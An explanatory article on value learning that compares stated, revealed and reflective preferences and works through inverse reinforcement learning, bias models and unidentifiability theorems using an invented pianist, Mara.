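# Learning what people value when their words, choices and considered judgements disagree

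## Three kinds of evidence about what a person wants

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence instead of pursuing a fixed goal that its designers wrote down. The three main kinds of evidence are what people say, what they choose, and what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought the matter over. Economists were debating the first two long before anyone used them to train machines. The three often conflict, even for the same person.

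Much AI research treats a system's goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. A commuter's reward function might give 10 to arriving on time, 3 to getting a seat and −5 to changing trains. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes two ways to supply this function. Designers can specify it up front, or the system can learn it from examples of human behaviour or from human feedback. The case for learning is mostly that specifying the function up front goes badly. King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, is the usual warning against taking a request too literally.

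Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out how hard it is to write down exactly how the different things a driver wants trade off against each other. Many people drive well, but few could put a number on how bad an abrupt stop is compared with how good it is to save two minutes. If a system learns by watching them, its designers don't have to write a reward function by hand, which Arora and Doshi (2018) name as the attraction of such methods in their survey. But as Gabriel observes, somebody still has to decide which behaviour or feedback to train on, and to justify that decision.

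### Choices, answers and second thoughts

A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices imply she wants, assuming she chooses what she prefers. A shopper who takes the brown loaf when the white one costs the same has revealed a preference for brown. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. In the standard history, as Hands retells it, this was part of an effort to remove psychology from the theory of consumer choice, although it became a distinct stage of that theory only in the 1950s.

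The definition is exact. Suppose a consumer buys a bundle of goods x at prices p, and another bundle y would have cost her no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y. Then she has revealed a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom adds that she should not, on some other occasion, reveal a preference for y over x. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace what followed. Houthakker extended the ban in 1950 from direct reversals to longer cycles, and in 1967 Afriat showed that a slightly looser version of Houthakker's condition holds for a finite list of purchases exactly when some utility function fits them all. (A utility function is the economists' counterpart of a reward function. Afriat's result needs one under which some small change would always leave the consumer better off, since a function that rated everything equally would fit any purchases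 whatever.)

A hypothetical shopper can fail the test in two days. On Monday, coffee costs 2 and a bun costs 1. She buys two coffees and one bun for 5, though one coffee and three buns would also have cost 5. On Tuesday, both cost 1, and she buys one coffee and three buns for 4, though Monday's basket would have cost only 3. No single fixed utility function of the kind Afriat requires produces both purchases. The test can't show whether she made a mistake on one of the days or had had enough coffee. Passing it wouldn't prove much about her welfare either, because a person can choose consistently and still regret every choice.

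A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants in a survey, an instruction or a rating. A dinner guest who answers "fish" when the host offers fish or lamb has stated one. Economists turned to surveys largely because some goods have no market in which to observe people's choices. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, credit Bowen (1943) and Ciriacy-Wantrup (1947) with proposing specially designed opinion surveys to value such goods, including beautiful landscape and soil conservation. Davis was the first economist to carry out such a survey, for his 1963 Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods. He treated the interviewer as a seller trying to get the highest bid from each visitor.

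Economists had already raised two objections to surveys like Davis's. Samuelson had argued in 1954 that people gain by understating their interest in a public good, because each can hope that others will pay for it. Milton Friedman had pointed out that a professional pool player makes shots that obey physics he could not explain. People may likewise maximise something without knowing it, so their own account of what they are doing may be worthless. In the first comparison, however, Davis and a colleague found that his survey figures were similar to estimates they inferred from the cost of visitors' travel. One comparison on one kind of good settles little, and according to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), researchers had been recording gaps between what people say they prefer and what they do since 1934.

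Carson and Hanemann regard the two sorts of evidence as complementary, which seems right. Purchases and journeys are real behaviour, but inferring the value of a forest from people's journeys requires many modelling assumptions. Researchers can use a survey to ask about the forest directly, or about a forest that does not exist yet, but the answers depend on how the question describes the proposed trade.

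Statements and choices can both mislead even when the observer has recorded them accurately. Gabriel notes that the preferences people reveal can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be "adaptive": people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment, and a system that learned from their choices would learn the lowered hopes. These problems motivate interest in a *reflective preference*, what a person would want after being informed and thinking the matter over. For example, a traveller who picks the cheapest flight may want a more expensive one after learning that the cheapest lands after midnight, eighty kilometres from the city. Li describes a similar idea, the "ideal" preferences that people would have if they were rational and informed. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so in practice an assistant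 gets only more statements and choices, at best made under better conditions.

People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences or ways of deciding. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed this structure in 1971. According to Pomona College's course notes on his paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a stronger kind of second-order desire, in which the person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who would like to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition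 against taking the drug but takes it anyway.

Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and what makes a creature a person, and his scheme does not by itself settle which desire an assistant should serve. The Pomona notes raise the questions of whether second-order desires are always what someone really wants, and why anyone should stop at the second order. Both questions apply here, since a wish to be someone who never rests can be as ill-considered as any craving. Evidence of meta-preferences also comes in the same three kinds as evidence of other preferences. The smoker can state hers, reveal it by throwing the packet away, or arrive at it after long reflection.

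### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning brought the inference of preferences from choices into machine learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) did the opposite, recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. For example, a function that gives every outcome zero makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring the function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This rule lets a computer solve the problem efficiently, but it provides no evidence that the resulting function is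 the person's own.

The word "optimal" in their problem is also a strong assumption. A person's *planner* is the process, including all its biases, that turns their reward function into behaviour. Suppose a driver sets out for the dentist on a Saturday and turns, from habit, onto the road to her office. Her reward function ranks the dentist above an empty office, but her planner includes the habit. An observer who assumed a perfect planner would conclude that she wanted to go to work. Most current methods assume instead that people usually, but not always, pick the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this model and criticises it because human departures from the best choice are often systematic.

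### What alignment papers mean by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the papers it examined on aligning AI with human values do not specify which sense of wanting they mean. The team started with four much-cited papers on training AI systems, chiefly from human preferences, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 after discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, including whether it defines or describes value, whether it locates values in revealed preferences or in principles, and whether it names the people whose values it is about. Other questions covered whether the paper treats values as one thing or many, as measurable or not, and as fixed or changing.

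By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles do in 9%. The annotators judged that 90% treat values as measurable, 87% use some form of utility maximisation, and 91% name no particular group of people.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, as it does here, but a version that adjusts for this is still only moderate, at 0.50. The text reports overall agreement of around 85%, yet the fifteen figures in the reliability table average about 70%. The finding on preferences versus principles is more reliable (85.5% agreement, kappa 0.47). The sample also limits what the 82%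 shows, because papers that cite landmark work on preference training will tend to be about preferences. The figure therefore describes that line of research better than the whole field, and the sample stops at 2024.

Some authors leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who assume that nobody needs to settle the hard philosophical questions before aligning a very capable research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. Leaving values undefined may do little harm for that aim, but it does more when a system is supposed to serve a particular person, because "preference" can then refer to quite different kinds of evidence. Smart and colleagues trace training on human ratings to revealed preference theory, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class a direct comparison between options as a stated preference. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot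 answers does make a choice, but her rating is a stated preference as defined above, because she is answering a question and seldom has to live with the result.

### Mara's evenings

Mara, an invented person, has an AI assistant that helps her plan her time. She watches videos on her phone on six evenings in ten and practises the piano on the other four. When the assistant asks, she says she wants to practise every evening. After thinking it over, she wants to practise most evenings, leave some idle, and keep learning from her own wrong notes instead of having software correct her recordings.

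If every evening offers the same two options, Mara breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, because she reveals a preference for videos on one evening and for the piano on another. The assistant needs a further explanation of her choices, and at least four explanations fit the six-four split.

| Reading | What lies behind the six and four | Help that would suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for videos | She likes both, and videos slightly more | Good videos and no reminders |
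| Temptation | She wants to practise and gives in once the phone is in her hand | A way to hold to her plan, such as a block on videos that she sets up beforehand |
| Taste for the mixture | Each is more enjoyable after some of the other | Help with alternating, and no push towards either |
| Idleness she endorses | She values having evenings on which she achieves nothing | Evenings that the assistant leaves alone |

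If the assistant wrongly treats a mild preference as temptation, it nags her even though she is content. If it makes the opposite mistake, it finds her ever better videos and she practises less than before.

The readings can also be true together. "Most evenings" means at least six in ten, and "some idle ones" means at least two, so her considered view implies practising on six to eight evenings instead of the present four. She would give up two to four of her six video evenings and keep the rest, though a count of evenings isn't enough to tell which ones she would keep.

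An assistant that correctly inferred that Mara wants to play better would have good reason to offer her the correction software, but she would not want it. Finding her own wrong notes is a *valued imperfection*, a flaw, limit or difficulty that a person would choose to keep if well informed. The assistant could log how often she plays in the evenings for a year without discovering this, because it concerns how she learns. It would have to ask her and give her time to think before she answered.

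## Inferring preferences from choices that contain mistakes

To infer what Mara values from her ten evenings, the assistant starts with a set of candidate reward functions and gives each an initial probability. It also needs a model of how a person with each reward function would choose. It then calculates how likely Mara's actual choices would be under each candidate and updates by Bayes' rule, which makes a candidate's new probability proportional to its old probability times that likelihood. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning repeats these steps as new choices come in.

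The hard part is modelling how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three models that most of the field uses. In the simplest, the person always takes the best action, while under *Boltzmann rationality* she usually does. Under *maximal causal entropy*, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her behaviour random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the bonus by suggesting that people with limited capacities avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. For example, a traveller may take a direct train even though a route with changes would be slightly faster if she made every connection.

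### The noisy-choice model

The Boltzmann model gives every option a probability that grows with its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all options

Here β is the *choice precision*, which other authors call the rationality constant or the temperature parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option. If one of two options is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. When one choice leads to others, the "value" of an option includes the best that can follow from it.

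With only two options, only the difference in their values matters. Suppose β = 1 and the assistant begins with three equally likely candidates for Mara's preferences.

| Candidate | Chance of videos on any evening | Probability after six video and four practice evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Practice is better by 1 | 27% | 6% |
| They are equally good | 50% | 52% |
| Videos are better by 1 | 73% | 42% |

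Ten evenings are too little evidence for the assistant to rule out that she is indifferent. If it also considers every value in between, the best fit is the one that makes videos 60% likely. On that estimate, videos are worth ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405 more to her than practice.

The figure depends on β because Mara's choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. At β = 2, videos would be worth 0.203 more, and at β = 0.1, 4.05 more. The sign of the difference doesn't depend on β, provided that β is positive and stays the same from evening to evening. With two fixed options, the estimated value is always higher for the one she picks more often.

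Treating mistakes as random is reasonable for slips of attention, which go in either direction, but poor for errors that consistently go in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model with random errors may predict this person's next cigarette very well and still get their values wrong.

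### The same evenings with present bias

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks, so that a person drops her plans when the time comes. Suppose an evening's practice has a value of −4 for Mara now, because of the effort, and +6 later, because she enjoys playing better. Watching videos has a value of 0, and she gives anything later only 0.6 of its full weight. Tonight, practice scores 0.6 × 6 − 4 = −0.4. With β = 1, she practises on 40.1% of evenings, and a record of ten evenings is too short to distinguish this from 40%. But without the discount, practice is worth 6 − 4 = +2.

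So two models fit the same record but give opposite answers about whether Mara values practice or videos more. Practice is worth 0.405 less to her than videos in the noisy-choice model, but 2 more in the present-bias model, where she keeps failing to act on that preference.

The inferred benefit also depends on how strong the assistant assumes the bias is. If the assistant knows that the burden of practice subtracts 4 from tonight's score, and assumes that score is −0.4, the discounted benefit must be 3.6. The assistant then divides 3.6 by the weight it assumes to get the full benefit, so a smaller weight gives a larger benefit.

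| Weight the assistant assumes Mara gives the future | Inferred later benefit | Inferred value of practice, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 (no present bias) | 3.6 | −0.4 |

It could help to observe a different kind of choice, in which Mara commits on Sunday to one activity for Thursday. On Sunday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so present bias discounts both. Practice then scores 0.6 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a present-biased Mara would commit to it 77% of the time. Under the plain noisy-choice model, she would still do so only 40% of the time. A few dozen such Sundays would distinguish these two models fairly well, but they would not settle whether her Sunday plan or her Thursday choice should count as what she wants.

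### Donuts, detours and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a system that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The choices include a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting up close.

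The agents discount the future hyperbolically. They weight an outcome d steps away by 1 ÷ (1 + kd), where k is the strength of the bias. The weight falls steeply at first and then flattens, which produces preference reversals. With k = 1 and time in days, an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

How such an agent behaves depends on whether it foresees its own reversals. Alice is "naive" and does not. She sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a Donut Store on the way and goes in. Beth, who is "sophisticated", has similar preferences but foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the store.

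The observer works backwards from the path an agent took to the agent's tastes, beliefs, noise and bias. It calculates how likely an agent with each combination of these, on a discrete grid, would be to take that path. From Alice's path, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by much, or she would have walked past the donuts. If the Noodle Shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

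In the test closest to Mara's evenings, the agent eats donuts in two episodes out of three and takes Beth's detour to the cafe in the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency makes it more likely that the agent prefers donuts, and can explain the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared the system with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations of Alice's or Beth's path, and temptation got the highest ratings. These judges knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already watched it go to the cafe twice. In the second, people without that background wrote explanations after seeing a version of Alice's path (31 people) or Beth's (40 people). The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the system and the people, but temptation now ranked below false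 beliefs and ordinary preferences for both. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the cafe.

I would put little weight on that last figure as a majority.

The authors give a margin of error of 7 points either way, but the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14, so the judges may have been evenly split. The experiments also test only whether the system reasons as onlookers do, and onlookers can be wrong about a person. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

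### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong one. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumed present bias instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

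Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, the process that turns a map and a reward function into behaviour. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Of the six types of agent, one was optimal, two had present bias (one naive and one sophisticated), one saw only nearby rewards, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in total. The team trained a neural network to stand in for the planner, and could then search for the reward function that best explained a given demonstrator's behaviour.

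Inferring preferences from choices that contain mistakes requires extra assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one method, they also supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they supplied none but initialised the network as a near-optimal planner. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

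| How the observer models the planner | Average score over twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% |

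When all the methods used the network, learning the planner beat both standard assumptions. But for the optimal demonstrator, exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planner scored only 86.9% even with some rewards known. The authors concluded that the loss from the network's imprecise planning was much larger than the benefit of learning.

Their full results look more favourable to learning than that. Exact calculation beat the method with known rewards on all six noiseless demonstrators, including the biased ones, but lost on five of the six noisy ones. For the noisy agent with no other bias, it scored 8.7% against the method's 91.4%. Real people are noisy, which favours learning, but they don't supply thousands of demonstrations with one unchanging bias, and Mara's assistant has only ten evenings to learn from.

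### When a bias gives more away

A known bias need not prevent an observer from inferring a person's preferences. If Mara preferred videos and always chose perfectly, she would watch them every evening, whether they were worth 0.1 more than practice or 10 more. If her choices were noisy, with β = 1, she would watch them on 52% of evenings in the first case and on nearly all of them in the second. An observer who knew β could therefore estimate how strongly she preferred videos from how often she chose practice.

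Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that, in some decision problems, a perfectly rational person's behaviour contains no information about which reward function she has, while a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour identifies it completely if the observer knows the probability of each choice.

Chan and colleagues also measured the effect in simulations. A rational planner values a situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. They altered one part of this calculation at a time. Changing the probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overrate their control over events, and changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness. They placed these simulated people in 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.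 An observer who knew the bias exactly then watched them for up to 30 steps.

The measure was log loss, which is lower when the observer gives the true reward function a higher probability. Given enough data, every type of bias led to better inference than perfect rationality at some strength, except a distorted view of gains and losses modelled on prospect theory. This comparison uses each bias at its best strength, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

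A driving simulation illustrates the reason. A car has to merge into traffic, and its driver has one of four possible reward functions. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, so the observer learned almost nothing about their preferences from watching them. Drivers who planned less far ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so the observer could infer that preference.

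All of this depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann chooser, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. But an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, often still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function, so the results don't show which biases real drivers have, or how strongly.

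### How wrong the assumed model can be

Skalse and Abate formalised this problem in general terms. In their notation, f is the model of choice that the observer assumes and g is the way the person really chooses. Both map a reward function to behaviour. If the true reward function is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and settles on some R for which f(R) = g(R*). They assume unlimited data, so more observation would not remove any error they find.

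They count the inference as sound if R and R* rank all possible courses of action in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens for exactly three kinds of change to a reward function, alone or combined:

- multiplying all the rewards by a positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward
- "potential shaping", which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ can be any function of the state

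The last of these adds a reward when a person enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves, so it doesn't change how plans rank.

A model that is sound when correct also tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward function with the same ranking as hers. It can therefore tolerate a wrong β. If Mara's true β is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as her true ones, but their order stays the same. Unmodelled present bias can change the order. Practice is worth +2 to Mara, but her present bias makes her act as a Boltzmann chooser would if it were worth −0.4, so the assistant infers the reverse order.

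The 2022 analysis treated reward functions as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between them to measure how bad an error is. Subtracting the numbers would not work, because values of +0.1 and −0.1 for practice are close together but lead to opposite choices, while +1 and +100 are far apart but lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate instead remove the harmless differences and scale both functions to a standard size before comparing them. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank everything alike and 1 when one is the exact negative of the other.

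By this measure, very mild errors in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. In their longer 2024 article, Skalse and Abate single out two sensitive parts of the model, the discount rate and the observer's beliefs about what each action leads to. Mara's table of weights is a small example of the first, since the inferred value of practice changes sign at a weight of 0.9.

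When a model fails the test, at least one reward function under consideration would be seriously misread, but most might not be, and prior knowledge can rule out the ones that would. So the theorems don't conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming a roughly correct bias often worked well in their simulations. They do mean that an assistant can't assume a small error in its model of Mara will produce only a small error about what she wants.

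### Work since 2025

Methods that infer preferences from choices still commonly assume that people choose optimally. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as assuming optimal behaviour plus decision noise, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as assuming an optimal expert. The 2026 paper adds a method that splits the reward function into several named values and learns how much weight each agent gives them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

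In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who does not yet know what she likes. A film viewer, for example, may try several genres before she discovers that she enjoys thrillers most, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. The observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most the loss from a single choice.

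But they also prove that under this assumption no method can reliably learn how much she values each option. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or far more. If her choices instead follow the Boltzmann formula and her estimates converge on her true values, an observer who knows β and fixes the total of the values can recover them from how often she picks each option. Chan and colleagues' point about noise thus also applies to a person who doesn't yet know her own tastes. If Mara took up the piano last month, she may spend some evenings watching videos only because she hasn't found out how much she enjoys playing.

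Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, drop the assumption that β is constant. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers and then train the chatbot to score well on it. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias shaped a given comparison. That comparison then gets its own precision:

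β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets the level of D at which the discount becomes substantial, and k sets how sharply β falls around that level. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 for a comparison with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9.

The team tested this on two datasets of questions designed to provoke known cognitive biases. They generated the feedback labels instead of collecting them from people, and the labels preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β.

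The collapse follows from the formula. A fixed β always favours the majority label, and training then pushes the chatbot to give the favoured answer nearly every time. If biased labels outnumber sound ones three to one, their β must be less than a third of the sound labels' β to reverse the majority.

How much the method helps depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. Accuracy rose by at most one percentage point for the four types where the judge's recognition was close to chance. The researchers also used a small set of labelled examples to correct the judge where it was systematically backwards, and they tuned k and θ on questions with known answers.

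Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They defend it by saying they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is fair for a probability puzzle with a correct answer. Mara spent six evenings on videos and four on practice, and the assistant would infer that she prefers practice if it gave the video evenings a β less than two thirds of that for the practice evenings. Her choices can't be checked against a correct answer, so an assistant that did this would be assuming, without testing, that she had given in to temptation.

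## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

Suppose the assistant observes Mara for years and finds that she always watches videos when she is tired and practises when she is rested. She is tired on six evenings in ten, so this rule explains the split exactly and leaves no random error to model. The assistant can now predict what she will do each evening, but it still can't tell whether she is doing what she wants when she is tired or failing to do it.

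Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018) that watching her for longer would not help. They treat a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The learner sees only the policy, π. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows π perfectly and knows how the environment works. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

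### Every reward function fits

The central theorem is that for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. Suppose someone claims that Mara loathes the piano and adores videos, whether she is tired or rested. Combined with a planner that always returns "videos when tired, practice when rested", this claim predicts her evenings perfectly. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could never produce π, such as one that returns "videos every evening" for every reward function.

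The same result holds if the assistant reasons with probabilities. Suppose each of the four combinations (videos or practice, tired or rested) has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of four possible policies to each reward function, so there are 4^81 planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return Mara's actual policy. If the assistant starts by treating all planners as equally likely, observing her policy therefore leaves its probabilities for her rewards unchanged. To learn anything about her rewards, it has to start by treating some planners as more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply anything about what ought to be without a further assumption.

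They also give a bound on how badly the learner could do. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it misses compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Here V^π(R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R, and V*(R) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve under R. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for learners with a corrupted reward signal.

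For a single evening with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant steers Mara to an activity worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An assistant that always picks the same activity risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. That is half the maximum, and by the theorem no assistant can guarantee less. The bound applies to the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is.

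### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any behaviour and would be useless or harmful to an assistant. The table shows them applied to Mara's rule, with a more believable pair for comparison.

| Planner | Rewards when tired (videos, practice) | Rewards when rested (videos, practice) | What the assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
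| Ignores rewards and follows the rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Every choice she makes is the best one |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Every choice she makes is the worst one |
| Takes the highest reward when rested, gives in to videos when tired | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | She needs help on tired evenings |

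In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Mara does and 0 to anything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of those rewards and has a planner that picks the lowest reward instead of the highest, so the reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same.

All four pairs make the same predictions, but an assistant would act on them differently. An assistant that assumed the greedy pair would leave her habits alone. One that assumed the anti-greedy pair would send her to the piano whenever she was tired and to her phone whenever she was rested. One that assumed the temptation pair would try to get her to practise every evening.

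### More situations do not help

Researchers have known since Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of this ambiguity disappears if the learner can watch the same person in more situations. They set aside what they call *representational* unidentifiability, which includes differences of scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an observer loses nothing by treating them as one function. They also don't require the learner to recognise someone who values everything equally, since such a person may behave in any way. The remaining kind, *experimental* unidentifiability, arises when the situations observed so far don't distinguish between two reward functions that would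 lead to different choices elsewhere.

To see how new situations help, suppose Mara always chose optimally and that an evening of duets was worth 1 to her, an evening of ironing 0, and an evening of videos some unknown amount in between. The assistant could offer her a choice between videos for certain and a draw with equal chances of duets and ironing. If she took the videos, they must be worth at least 0.5 to her, and the next draw could have a 75% chance of duets. Each choice would halve the range of possible values, so ten choices would locate the value of videos to within a thousandth.

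Amin and Singh proved that when the learner can set up any environment with a fixed set of states and actions, it needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about the rewards that can be learned from behaviour. When it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

But they assume an optimal chooser throughout. If Mara may be making mistakes, she may have chosen videos over the 50% draw because she values videos highly or because she is drawn to certainty more than she would like. New experiments also cannot rule out the degenerate pairs, because a policy already specifies what she would do in each situation, and a planner that ignores rewards could produce any choice she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count irrationality as a further source of ambiguity, one that observing someone in many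 tasks does not necessarily resolve.

### Why simpler explanations are no safer

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, favours the degenerate pairs, although it usually helps learners get around theorems of this kind. For example, infinitely many rules continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect 10 because the rule that gives it is simplest.

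They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, whereas a million random digits have high complexity. Applying the planner to the reward function in the simplest pair that fits Mara's behaviour yields her policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for that pair. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does, and take the highest reward". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong explained the result in plain language in a short talk, saying that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

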